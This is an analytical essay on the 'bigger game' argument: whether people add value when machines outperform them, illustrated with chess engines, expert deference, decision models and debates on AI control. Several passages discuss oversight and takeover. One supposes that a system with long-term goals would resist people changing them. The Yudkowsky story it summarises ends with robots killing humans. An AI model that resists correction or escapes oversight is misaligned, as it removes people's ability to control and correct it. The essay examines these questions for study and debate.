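# The "bigger game" argument: can a person who understands the wider context still add value when a machine is better at the narrow task?

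## The argument, illustrated with a chess engine

According to the "bigger game" argument, people who understand the wider context can still contribute when a machine outperforms them at a narrow task. A narrow task has a fixed measure of success, such as winning a chess game or predicting a diagnosis. The wider context is whatever lies outside the task and determines whether doing it well is what the person wants. On this view, a person can accept the machine's answers on the task and still keep charge of the objective, which is what the person wants overall rather than the measure the machine optimises. Chess is a convenient illustration because machines passed the best human players decades ago and the game has an unusually good scale for measuring the gap.

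### Engines and ratings

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations from a position, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a specialised machine, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, in the last major match between a reigning world champion and a computer.

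Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. If draws were impossible, the expected score would simply be the chance of winning. Strong players draw often, so for them it overstates that chance somewhat.

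Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Elo ratings of about 1000 for a beginner, 1800 for a strong club player, 2795 for Kasparov when he lost to Deep Blue, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest rating any person has reached. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish, a free open-source engine, at 3700. The gap between Carlsen at his peak and Stockfish is about as large as the gap between a beginner and a strong club player. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about one point in 112 games against Stockfish, and the essay adds that the point would almost certainly come from two draws.

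The exact rating depends on the list. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engine gets. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports the same version at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for variants that shuffle the starting position, and advises readers to consult other lists. These ratings come from games between engines, so the gap to human ratings is an extrapolation. Even against an engine rated 3553, Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games. The engines also keep improving. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, and up to 44 from version 18 to version 19.

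### The premises

With an engine of this kind in view, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The engine picks better moves than the person, where "better" means more likely to win.
2. The moves serve a purpose beyond winning, and the engine does not represent that purpose.
3. The person knows the purpose.
4. Therefore the person can defer to the engine on moves and still add value.

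Deference here means adopting the machine's answer to a question in place of one's own. The ratings establish premise 1. They also make deference easy, because a person can benefit from the engine's moves without understanding them. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, makes the point with Stockfish, whose moves are hard to predict even though it is easy to predict that it will win. Someone who knows only how the pieces move could beat a world champion by copying Stockfish's moves.

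Premise 2 holds by design. Stockfish's developers trained its evaluation on hundreds of billions of chess positions, and the program accepts only positions and commands, so a user cannot tell it who the opponent is or why the game is taking place. *Chess bots do not have goals* gives a reason to expect the same of any program trained only on chess. Capacity used to represent the outside world is unavailable for finding moves, so training does not tend to produce such representations. This reason applies only to chess programs, since training on human conversation, for instance, rewards a machine for representing what people want from their games.

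The conclusion also requires that winning sometimes doesn't serve the person's purpose, and that the person can tell when. A player who wants only the prize money has nothing to add at the board, because winning serves that purpose, but may have added something earlier by choosing to enter that tournament. Carlsen made a similar choice when he decided whether his world title was worth defending, and no engine's evaluation was relevant to it. According to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, he declined to defend the title again after 2021, citing a lack of motivation, and turned towards faster games and a format that randomises the starting position, which makes memorised engine analysis largely useless.

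### A parent plays a child

Suppose a parent is playing chess against a child and can consult an engine. The parent values a win at 1 and the child's continued interest in chess at 10, and is choosing between two moves.

| | Chance of winning | Chance the child stays interested | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.99 |
| Move B | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.60 |

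The engine correctly ranks A first because A wins more often. The parent is also right to play B, which is worth nearly twice as much.

This result does not depend on the particular weights. Let w be the value of the child's interest, with a win still worth 1. Then B is better whenever 0.60 + 0.7w is greater than 0.99 + 0.3w, which is whenever w exceeds 0.975. A parent who cares about the child's interest just as much as about winning should therefore play B. With w at 10, B is better as long as it raises the chance of keeping the child interested by more than 3.9 percentage points, so a parent with only a rough sense of the child's moods can still choose better than an engine that knows the moves perfectly but ignores the child's interest.

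The conclusion's phrase "defer to the engine on moves" needs a careful reading, because the parent does not play the engine's move. The parent overrides the engine by rejecting its recommendation and acting on their own judgment, but still defers to it on how often each move wins, accepting its figures of 0.99 and 0.60. So the arrangement depends on being able to take one answer from the machine and combine it with other considerations.

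Sometimes a person cannot do that, because a move may win 99 times in 100 only if the engine also picks every later move, which the parent couldn't work out alone. *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* describes this dilemma, in which a player must decide whether to choose the best move, without being able to understand it, if making it work means giving up all future control. A parent who accepts the first move therefore lets the engine play the rest of the game and loses any later chance to go easy on the child.

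### A machine that understands more

Suppose the machine can also estimate the child's interest, from a camera or from how long the child kept playing after earlier defeats. It can then fill in both columns of probabilities, and its figures may well be better than the parent's. Perhaps this child can tell when an adult is holding back and finds it dull, so B's true chance of keeping the child interested is 0.2. B is then worth 2.6 and A is worth 3.99, so a parent who overrides the machine on instinct does harm while believing the override helps. The parent still supplies the weights needed to combine the two columns into a choice.

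Suppose the machine can also infer the weights from a long record of this parent throwing games. The inference can be crude, since any estimate above 0.975 leads to B. The machine recommends B before the parent types anything, and the parent thinks it over and agrees. The parent's involvement has not improved this move. It would have if the inference had been badly off (at an estimate of 0.5, the machine would score A at 1.14 and B at 0.95, and so recommend A), or if the parent's priorities had changed since the last recorded game.

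The parent may also want to be the one who chooses. That preference would be another item in the objective, with its own weight. A sufficiently capable machine could infer that weight too, and leave the decision to the parent whenever the weight was high enough. If such an inference can't account for something about the parent's choosing, that something must not be a preference.

### Four things a person might contribute

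In the original example, the parent was doing several jobs at once, all of which fall under "knowing the wider context." Improvements in the machine affect these jobs differently, so the later sections test each one separately.

The parent had private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the machine lacks, such as that this child sulks after quick defeats or slept badly. Such facts can make a large difference, as the 3.9-point margin showed. They are also the easiest contribution to lose, because the parent can tell the machine or a sensor can detect them.

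The parent also supplied the objective. A machine can learn the ten-to-one weighting as a fact about the parent, just as it can learn the child's bedtime, and in that sense the objective is only more information. But that weighting is correct because the parent wants it, and no improvement in the machine's estimates changes that, so the parent remains the source of the standard. Being the source takes no skill and hardly any participation, since a parent has preferences even while asleep, so it is debatable whether it counts as adding value.

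A third possibility is that a person notices when the machine goes wrong by its own measure. This still happens with the strongest engines. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search reaches far enough ahead for the fifty-move rule to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Readers replying to the essay note that blocked positions like this one are rare and that the developers have had little reason to fix the fault. The essay's author recalls outcalculating an engine only once outside constructed positions, on a puzzle that took hours of work with a friend. The essay concludes that a machine can have gaps like this and still beat everybody.

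To use the gaps, a person has to know when to trust their own judgment over the engine's. If a person can neither predict a machine's errors in some domain nor improve on its choices, the machine is efficient relative to that person, and the person can't add value this way.

Last, the parent had legitimate authority to decide. A stranger at the next table who was both a grandmaster and a child psychologist would choose better than the parent on every point in the example, but would still have no right to decide how the child spends the afternoon. The parent's authority comes from their relationship to the child, so a machine doesn't gain it by being more skilful. This authority may be the part of the parent's role that a machine could not take over, however well it inferred preferences.

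A person's authority can amount to only nominal control, in which they keep the formal right to decide but the machine in effect determines the decision. People can also give up their authority. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* considers AI systems that pursue broad goals, possibly related to human preferences, "without humans necessarily being in control or having veto power", and identifies economic or political competitive advantage as the main reason anyone would build them.

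Private information and error-catching can both produce complementarity, which means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. We can test for this by looking at results, such as those of human and engine teams in chess. A person's authority over a machine can be justified without complementarity. When people talk about staying in charge of a machine, they mostly mean supervising it by setting the objective, checking the work, and keeping the power to stop or correct it. Checking the work depends on skill, but the other parts of the role may not.

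### The modest claim and the strong claim

The modest version of the argument is that a person who knows what a game is for can add value alongside today's engines, which do not represent that purpose. This is true but not very surprising, because Stockfish's developers built it without any representation of what a game is for, and any parent knows that.

The strong claim is that people will keep such a role however capable machines become. The modest claim gives it little support, because premise 2 describes how present engines work and might not hold for a different machine. The strong claim therefore needs something to replace premise 2. Private information is a poor candidate, since machines can acquire it, and error-catching gets harder as the errors become fewer and stranger. The remaining candidates are the objective and the authority to decide, but anyone who relies on them has to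 show that they give people more than a nominal role.

Kasparov concludes from the history of machines that they will take over the "more menial aspects of cognition" and free people for curiosity, creativity and beauty. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* calls this the "Kasparov Reply". It works only if there are worthwhile tasks that machines do not reach, and top-level chess was not menial before machines mastered it. Stafford's version is stronger because it does not depend on people being better at anything. He observes that chess has grown more popular since Deep Blue because people like playing it and care about the players. He argues that its meaning never came from performance, and that AI neither values nor intends things. If he is right, people still supply the objective and are the reason the result matters, but this does not show that their involvement improves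 the result.

Others focus on how chess differs from the rest of the world. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory objects to picturing loss of control as a battle that AI wins through superior ability, because people outside chess can use all their tools, including AI. This argument holds as long as AI systems remain tools, which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said he thinks they will. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024), which discusses his remark, makes no firm prediction either way but rejects chess as evidence, because most economically valuable activity involves opportunity costs and chess does not. Spectators lose nothing by choosing to watch people play, whereas a firm that keeps a slower human decision-maker loses whatever the faster machine would have earned.

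## The case for delegating the moves and keeping the goal

The strong claim needs support that does not depend on the machine lacking information. Its best support starts from two ideas: deferring to a machine about facts does not change a person's goals, and better facts can make it more worthwhile to work out what those goals require in a particular case.

### Deferring without surrendering

Someone who accepts a forecaster's 70 per cent chance of rain still decides whether to hold the wedding outdoors. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own, and compares it to granting power of attorney. The person who defers hands over only the opinions, and still supplies the options and judges what each outcome is worth.

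Deference can also be local, covering some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues observe that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Local deference to a chess engine would cover any decision that depends only on who wins, but the parent playing a child faced a decision that also depended on something else.

A person who defers to a machine may have information the machine lacks. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004), a paper on how objective chances should guide belief, distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. One is that the expert has more information. In that case you should copy the expert's answer: if their probability for A is x, yours should be x too. Copying is safe only if the expert already knows everything relevant that you know.

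The other kind of expert is better at drawing conclusions from information, and may lack some of yours. For this kind, the rule is

P(A | E, and the expert's probability for A given E is x) = x,

where E is what you have learned. In words: on learning E, adopt the expert's probability for A given E. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser of this kind a guru, and puts the rule roughly as believing what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence.

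Suppose a diagnostic program puts the chance that a patient has a blood clot at 20 per cent. The doctor knows that the patient has just taken a long flight, and the program does not. Suppose also that, by the program's own estimates, 60 per cent of patients with a clot have recently flown, against 15 per cent of patients without one. The program's probability for a clot given the flight is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5,

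and the doctor should move to 50 per cent. A doctor who instead went straight to 90 per cent, because clots after flights are memorable, would be overriding the program. The flight is a good reason to abandon the figure of 20 per cent, but it is no reason to prefer the doctor's arithmetic to the program's.

A different error arises if the flight was already in the patient's record. The program has then used it to reach its first answer of 50 per cent, and a doctor who adjusts for the flight again, by the same factor, will reach 80 per cent by counting it twice. So a person with private information should give it to the machine and check the new figure before overriding the machine's answer. This is harder when the machine, like Stockfish, cannot take in the information. The person must then guess what the machine would have concluded, which is the kind of inference the machine does better.

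The rule also does not establish who deserves this treatment. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with two possibilities in which the expert always gives the true one a probability of 20 per cent. Tossing a coin would be better than betting with this expert. Yet the expert passes a popular test for deference, which is based on what the expert would think after learning its own opinions. Because those opinions are reliably wrong, learning them reveals the truth, and the revised opinion is perfect. Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a stronger test, in which the person must expect to decide better with the opinions the expert actually has. Ratings give a chess player good grounds to expect this of an engine, but a board of directors consulting a machine about a ten-year strategy would have few completed trials to go on.

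A person who follows the rule gives their private information to the machine. But the machine can have all of that information without anyone having specified how much it is worth to avoid missing a blood clot.

### Prediction and judgment

Economists have modelled that remaining part of the decision. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) splits a decision into a prediction of which state the world is in and a judgment of what each action would be worth in that state. Standard decision theory assumes that these values are known, but in this model a person has to spend time working them out. For example, a bank may have an excellent estimate of the chance that a card payment is fraudulent and still need to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer.

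This partly answers the worry that supplying an objective takes no skill. Somebody has to think about how a hospital should weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer.

The basic model has two possible states and two actions. The safe action yields S in both states. The risky action yields either R or r in each state, where R > S > r, and the person learns which only by thinking about that state. Before any thinking, the chance that it yields R in a given state is v. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the person should choose the safe action by default, and should still choose it after learning that the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other, as long as the state remains uncertain.

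Each period of thinking succeeds with probability λ, and waiting a period multiplies the payoff by δ, which is less than 1. The effective quality of the person's judgment is then

q = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ),

which rises towards 1 as the person thinks faster. With a perfect prediction, the person needs to think only about the state that will occur, and expects q(vR + (1 − v)S), or S if thinking is not worth the wait. Prediction without judgment adds nothing. A person who knows the state but has no idea what the risky action pays in it will still play safe.

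To see how the two interact, take S = 6, R = 10, r = 0, v = 0.5 and two equally likely states. The model then gives these expected payoffs:

| Quality of judgment, q | Without prediction | With perfect prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 0.94 | 6.35 | 7.52 | 1.17 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

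Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the value of the other. With these numbers, prediction and judgment are complements when q is between 0.75 and about 0.94. Below 0.75, the person thinks too slowly for judgment to be worth using, even with a prediction. Above about 0.94, the two are substitutes. Without a prediction, a person who judges that well would often think through both states, so a prediction saves them some of that work and makes further improvement in their judgment less valuable. The paper's abstract mentions only that judgment must not be too difficult, but its second proposition also includes the upper limit.

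Cheaper prediction can raise the value of judgment, within limits. Whether it also raises the value of people depends on who does the judging, and Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that only humans can. Their reason in 2018 was that an AI had no way to infer a person's payoffs, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings. That reason is weaker now that developers routinely train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which is a rough way of learning what people value. In their basic model, they also assume that each judgment expires once the person acts on it, which leaves a machine no past judgments to learn from.

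The same paper relaxes this when it discusses automation. The situations a business might meet can be ordered from most common to rarest. The common ones come up so often that people know what to do and can program a machine to do it. In the rarest, nobody can predict well enough to improve on a default, which a machine can also follow. That leaves people the situations in between, where the machine can identify the situation but nobody has yet written down the right response.

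Better prediction extends this band towards rare situations, which makes more work for people, while recorded judgment shrinks it by letting machines handle the common ones. Self-driving cars are an example of the second process, since prediction was enough to automate driving only because somebody could already say what a car should do in each situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that as better prediction calls for more human judgment, it will also create more opportunities to study and program that judgment. On this account, people keep a role for as long as unfamiliar situations arrive faster than machines learn from the familiar ones. That could continue for a long time, but the model does not determine whether it will. The model also does not guarantee that the people who have the role now will keep it. In a cancer case, the judgment might pass from the radiologist to a doctor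 involved later in the patient's care.

### Facts and values

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks some judgments could be closed to machines altogether. In IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), he separates fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and a patient should want the most accurate reader of the scan, human or not. He expects the best AI eventually to beat both people and human-machine teams on such tasks, as happened in chess. What immigration policy a country should have is a question of judgment, because the answer depends on what its people value and no single answer is right. Once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

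This position is stronger than one that rests on human skill, because it would hold however accurate the machine became. But many decisions mix the two. One reader replying to Schneier imagines good evidence that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A society might still find the deaths they cause less acceptable than the deaths it has now. Whether to allow the cars depends on both the number of deaths, which is a fact, and how acceptable those deaths are. Even with the tumour, where the diagnosis is factual, the decision to operate also requires a view about what the patient would give up for a better chance of living longer.

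A defender can reply that people and machines share each decision rather than take different kinds of decision. The machine supplies the factual part and people supply the rest, much as in the economists' model. This seems right to me as a description of what is at stake, though it gives up the convenience of handing whole decisions to one side or the other. It also doesn't settle who recognises which cases are hard enough to send back. If the machine does this, it is already making some of the judgments that were meant to be left to people.

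Another reader goes further and argues that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best policy, which AI could find more easily than people could. On this view, people must still make that first decision, which is a very clear example of setting an objective. But if everything after it is calculation, it could also be the last objective they set.

### People with tools against a machine with plans

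In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak and Edelman forecast that people who keep the goal will not lose out to rivals who let a machine set strategy as well as choose the moves. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will outperform people in many technical fields, and doubt only that the second firm would have a large advantage.

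Their argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals in their sense, because others can evaluate the product on its own merits. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They argue that AI could take control only if, in several important fields, powerful systems with long-term goals were much more useful than any AI limited to short-term goals. Otherwise people could keep up by using the short-term kind.

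Barak and Edelman give several reasons to doubt that this second condition holds. Weather models beat simple rules of thumb over days, but their advantage fades as the forecast lengthens, and the two expect the same pattern in forecasts about companies and countries. They also cite army test scores for Swedish men. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They reason that if skill at processing information decided who succeeded at the top, firms would pick their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent.

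Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a human executive can benefit from an adviser's work without being able to reproduce it. If an AI adviser proposes selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example, the executive can follow the reasoning and watch the result. But an AI chief executive might pursue a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm follows it blindly to the end. They doubt that a sensible board would agree to this.

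The Swedish scores are weak evidence here because they only compare people with one another, which gives little indication of what a much larger advantage would be worth. Firms also choose executives for traits the test does not measure. The argument from unpredictability is better, though a rival could benefit from making slightly better decisions every day for ten years without seeing ten years ahead. One reader of the essay adds that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so the burden is on Barak and Edelman to rule out every such plan.

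AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little human input, have since weakened another of the argument's supports. Barak and Edelman expected reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, to have trouble with long tasks. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts survive, but only about 3 in 100,000 hundred-step attempts do. Developers have nevertheless used reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, especially in software, where automated tests provide a clear reward and an agent can often recover from a bad step.

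A finished program still counts as a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, however many steps it took, so these agents leave the central forecast about running companies and countries largely untested. But they do change the human executive's position. The adviser in the thought experiment proposed one decision at a time, with reasons. An agent may make hundreds of choices between human checks, and may settle a good deal of strategy without anyone recognizing those choices as strategic.

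### Control without superior intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of engineering to argue, similarly, that people can control AI without being more intelligent than it. Control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and people get most of theirs from tools and institutions. Many of the tools for controlling AI are already familiar from other industries, including audits, monitoring, restrictions on what a system can access, and fail-safes that shut it down when something looks wrong. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts off a faulty appliance without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

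Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory work moved from manual labour towards running and monitoring machines. Specification takes a lot of effort, as anyone who has commissioned software from an outside firm knows. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms will have a commercial reason to keep control, since a poorly controlled system would make too many errors to be worth using.

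The argument is most convincing where a failure is visible and the system can be stopped with little disruption. A circuit breaker works because an electrician knows in advance what current is dangerous. An equivalent limit is harder to set for an AI agent that negotiates contracts, because a harmful action can look much like a useful one. A firm that restricts the agent's access enough to make it safe may lose much of what it bought the agent for.

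Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited how far their view extends. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both groups agreed that strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect that to happen, so the agreement did not change their forecast. But the strong claim covers machines of any capability, and they support it less than the title of their essay might suggest.

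### What the arrangement requires

Each of these arguments treats the goal as something a person can state apart from the methods. In the economists' model, each payoff is assigned to an action in a given state, so a person who cares about methods can count them as part of the action. This is legitimate, but it multiplies the work, since 20 possible actions and 50 possible states make 1,000 payoffs to judge. A capable machine will also propose actions that nobody has judged because nobody had thought of them. A sales manager who tells an agent to raise revenue may realize only afterwards that the goal included not misleading elderly customers.

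The person must also be able to tell when to step in. Under Hall's rule, that means knowing which facts the machine lacks. In Schneier's arrangement it means recognising a hard case, and for Barak and Edelman's executive it means recognising bad advice. People's record of overriding statistical predictions gives some reason to doubt that they have these skills. Someone who steps in at the wrong moments may do worse than someone who never steps in, even if both have the right goal.

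Finally, the machine has to accept correction. Stockfish does, because it stops when the user closes the program and has no plans beyond the game. Barak and Edelman's short-term systems are designed to come close to this, since a system whose goal ends with the task has little reason to resist being switched off afterwards. They concede in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, though they think this would be easier to avoid than making a deliberately long-term system share human goals. A system with long-term goals would have a reason to stop people from changing them, and would be more likely to succeed if it understood those people well.

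## The case that a weaker partner adds nothing

Delegation works well only if the person steps in at the right moments. Some critics of the "bigger game" argument doubt that such moments exist once a machine is good enough. They think a person who wants to override a much stronger machine has usually just failed to understand it, so a weaker partner does best by not intervening.

### Efficiency relative to a person

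The main concept behind this view is efficiency relative to a person, which comes from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A machine is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't tell whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

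An efficient machine can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. Any reasoning that revealed the error to you would also be available to the machine, which could correct for it. Arbital compares this with the efficient markets hypothesis. The share prices of large companies sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but people who think they can reliably predict 10 per cent changes over the next month are mistaken.

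When a chess engine makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Suppose one engine move in 1,000 is a mistake, and the player notices every mistake but also objects to one sound move in 20. Over 1,000 moves, the player will raise about 51 objections and be right about one. Acting on all of them would remove one mistake and spoil about 50 sound moves.

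Whether a machine is efficient depends on whom you compare it with. According to Arbital's entry, chess engines were not efficient relative to all of humanity, because a move that looked like a mistake to a grandmaster with hours to think might really be one. Engines have become stronger since then, but Stockfish is still not efficient in the blocked positions it misjudges, since a competent player can predict that its score will be too high. A reader commenting on the entry gives Google Maps as a more everyday example, and estimates that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance that they are.

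Another reader tries to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew about, and it would predict its own remaining errors better than people could, so nobody could predict an error that it had missed. The second step is weak because a machine can be better overall at finding errors and still miss a few that somebody else can see, as Stockfish does.

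A third commenter asks why efficiency should matter so much. The commenter argues that a machine smarter than people in some ways can already be valuable or dangerous, and that becoming smarter in every way doesn't change the kind of safety problem it poses, but does make it harder for people to do anything useful. Someone replying in the same thread accepts that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends it as a plausible result of enough cognitive power. The commenter seems right about safety, since a machine needn't outdo people at everything to do harm. But efficiency matters a great deal to the "bigger game" argument, which is about whether people can still do anything useful.

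### A club player offers to help

Eliezer Yudkowsky dramatised the point in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town chess club player, loses to Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, and then proposes that they play as a team. Humman reasons that every player has different strengths, so each of them could cover the other's weaknesses.

Assi replies that Humman surely knows many things that Assi doesn't, and could teach him much if Assi knew what to ask. But chess is much narrower than the world, and one player can simply be better at it than another. Humman is therefore unlikely to have any good chess advice that he could "knowingly offer". He will sometimes prefer a better move than Assi's, just as the ordinary player was right about one objection in 51, but he can't tell when, and Assi could find out only by redoing the analysis himself.

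This reply gives considerable support to the "bigger game" argument. Outside chess, people's experiences differ so much that even a far weaker thinker may have useful private information, provided the stronger one knows what to ask. But the stronger player may understand the wider context too. Assi, for example, has aims beyond winning. He prolongs his games so that his opponents can learn from them, and he lets the youngest children take a piece or two, though never win. This is the same kind of choice the parent made when playing a child, and Assi needs no advice from Humman to make it.

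Humman later argues with a young woman called Tessa, first about chess and then about AI. He appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Tessa explains it with two countries. The first needs one hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while the second needs two minutes for a sausage and one minute for a bun. If the second country trades a bun for a sausage, it gets the sausage for one minute's work instead of two, and the first gets the bun for one hour's work instead of two.

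The gains disappear if shipping costs more than the food is worth, or if the buyer has to check every sausage for rot. Tessa thinks the same would happen with Humman's advice, because Assi would take longer to explain a chess problem to him than to solve it.

Even where trade is worthwhile, it differs from complementarity because the weaker partner saves the stronger one's time without improving any of its answers. Saving time helps only while the stronger partner's time is scarce, and a machine's owner can often run another copy.

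Humman and Tessa discuss AI moments before two mosquito-sized robots kill them both. Humman expects any machine to be better than people at some things and worse at others, which would always leave people some work. Tessa answers that people can use a machine's weakness only if they can find it. Another International Master might exploit the gaps in Assi's play, but Humman can't, and she expects a superintelligence to have the same advantage over everyone. She adds that it could also build better workers than people. If ants could talk and trade, she says, we would probably find jobs for them, but only because our engineers can't yet build better ants that don't need paying.

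The ending requires an extra assumption about what the machine wants, because a machine would not necessarily kill a useless partner. Tessa has in effect already made this point by observing that a powerful country that refrains from taking a weaker people's land must care about something besides wealth.

Many readers thought Humman was too foolish to represent anyone. One argued that hardly anybody influential denies that machines could become very smart. The same reader argued that comparative advantage will hold between human and AI labour for years, if not decades. Another said that people at Google DeepMind use comparative advantage as a reason to expect AI to turn out well. The first reader's forecast is compatible with Tessa's conclusion, which concerns a much more capable machine. The forecast is also enough to support the modest version of the "bigger game" argument, but not the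 strong one.

Others objected to Tessa's account of chess skill. She compares players by the quality of their moves in each position, as though that quality didn't depend on the opponent. In a blog post replying to her, *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, apriiori points out that elite players sometimes choose openings that an engine rates as much as 0.3 of a pawn worse, because they expect a particular opponent to be unprepared. In very fast games, they may give up half a pawn or more to reach a complicated position that they expect to handle better than their opponent.

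This gives a weaker partner something to offer. A club player who has faced the same opponent for 20 years may know that the opponent panics when his king is exposed, which would help an engine whose calculations assume the best reply. But this is again private information, and a machine could learn it from the opponent's old games. apriiori doesn't defend Humman's view of himself, and agrees that a machine able to trounce humanity is possible.

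One commenter on the story cites a 2020 DeepMind paper, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, which describes a more general pattern. Players of similar skill can have styles that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but when the gap in skill is large, the more skilled player usually wins. So being good at different things is a good reason to team up with someone about as skilled as you are, but a much weaker reason when the gap is as wide as Humman's.

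### The arithmetic of a second opinion

The arithmetic of combining estimates is kinder to weak partners than Assi was. Suppose a machine and a person each estimate the same quantity. Both are right on average and their errors are independent. The variance of the errors, meaning their average squared size, is 1 for the machine and 9 for the person. If the person's estimate gets weight w and the machine's gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

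(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 9.

Suppose a person and a machine make independent, unbiased estimates, and the person's typical error is three times the machine's. If the machine's error variance is 1, the best weighted average puts a weight of 0.1 on the person's estimate and lowers the variance to 0.9. Equal weights raise it to 2.5. The person helps only if their weight is below 0.2, so people who trust themselves twice as much as they should lose the whole benefit.

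This example shows that a machine can be much more accurate than a person without being efficient relative to them. If the person's estimate is 10 units higher than the machine's, the machine's estimate will on average be about 1 unit too low, and anyone who sees both estimates can predict this.

Still, the person's contribution shrinks quickly as the machine improves. If the machine's error variance falls to 0.01 while the person's stays at 9, the best weight for the person is about 0.001, which reduces the variance by about 0.1 per cent. Any weight above about 0.002 makes the combined estimate worse than the machine's alone. The person adds something in theory, but hardly anyone could set the weight that precisely.

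Shared errors can remove even this gain. A doctor and a diagnostic program may have learned from the same textbooks, or the same blurred scan may mislead both. If their errors have correlation ρ, the combined variance in the first example grows by 2w(1 − w) × 3ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, giving the person a weight of 0.1 produces a variance of 1.008, slightly worse than the machine alone. The best weight is about 0.05, which reduces the machine's variance by less than 2 per cent.

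When the correlation between the two errors is one third, the best weight for the person's estimate is zero. The person's error then behaves like the machine's error plus extra noise, so their estimate can't help correct the machine's. Above one third, the best combination moves slightly away from the person's estimate.

### When both have seen the same evidence

Independent evidence can be very valuable, even from a source that is nearly useless alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one flag is considered, the patient's chance of having the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both independently flag the same patient, it is 83.1 per cent.

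In their main model, the person's and the machine's evidence is only partly independent. Each sees some cues from a large pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity, and averages them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has.

Each side's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so it grows with the number of cues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H the person's precision and τ_A the machine's. The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the machine alone.

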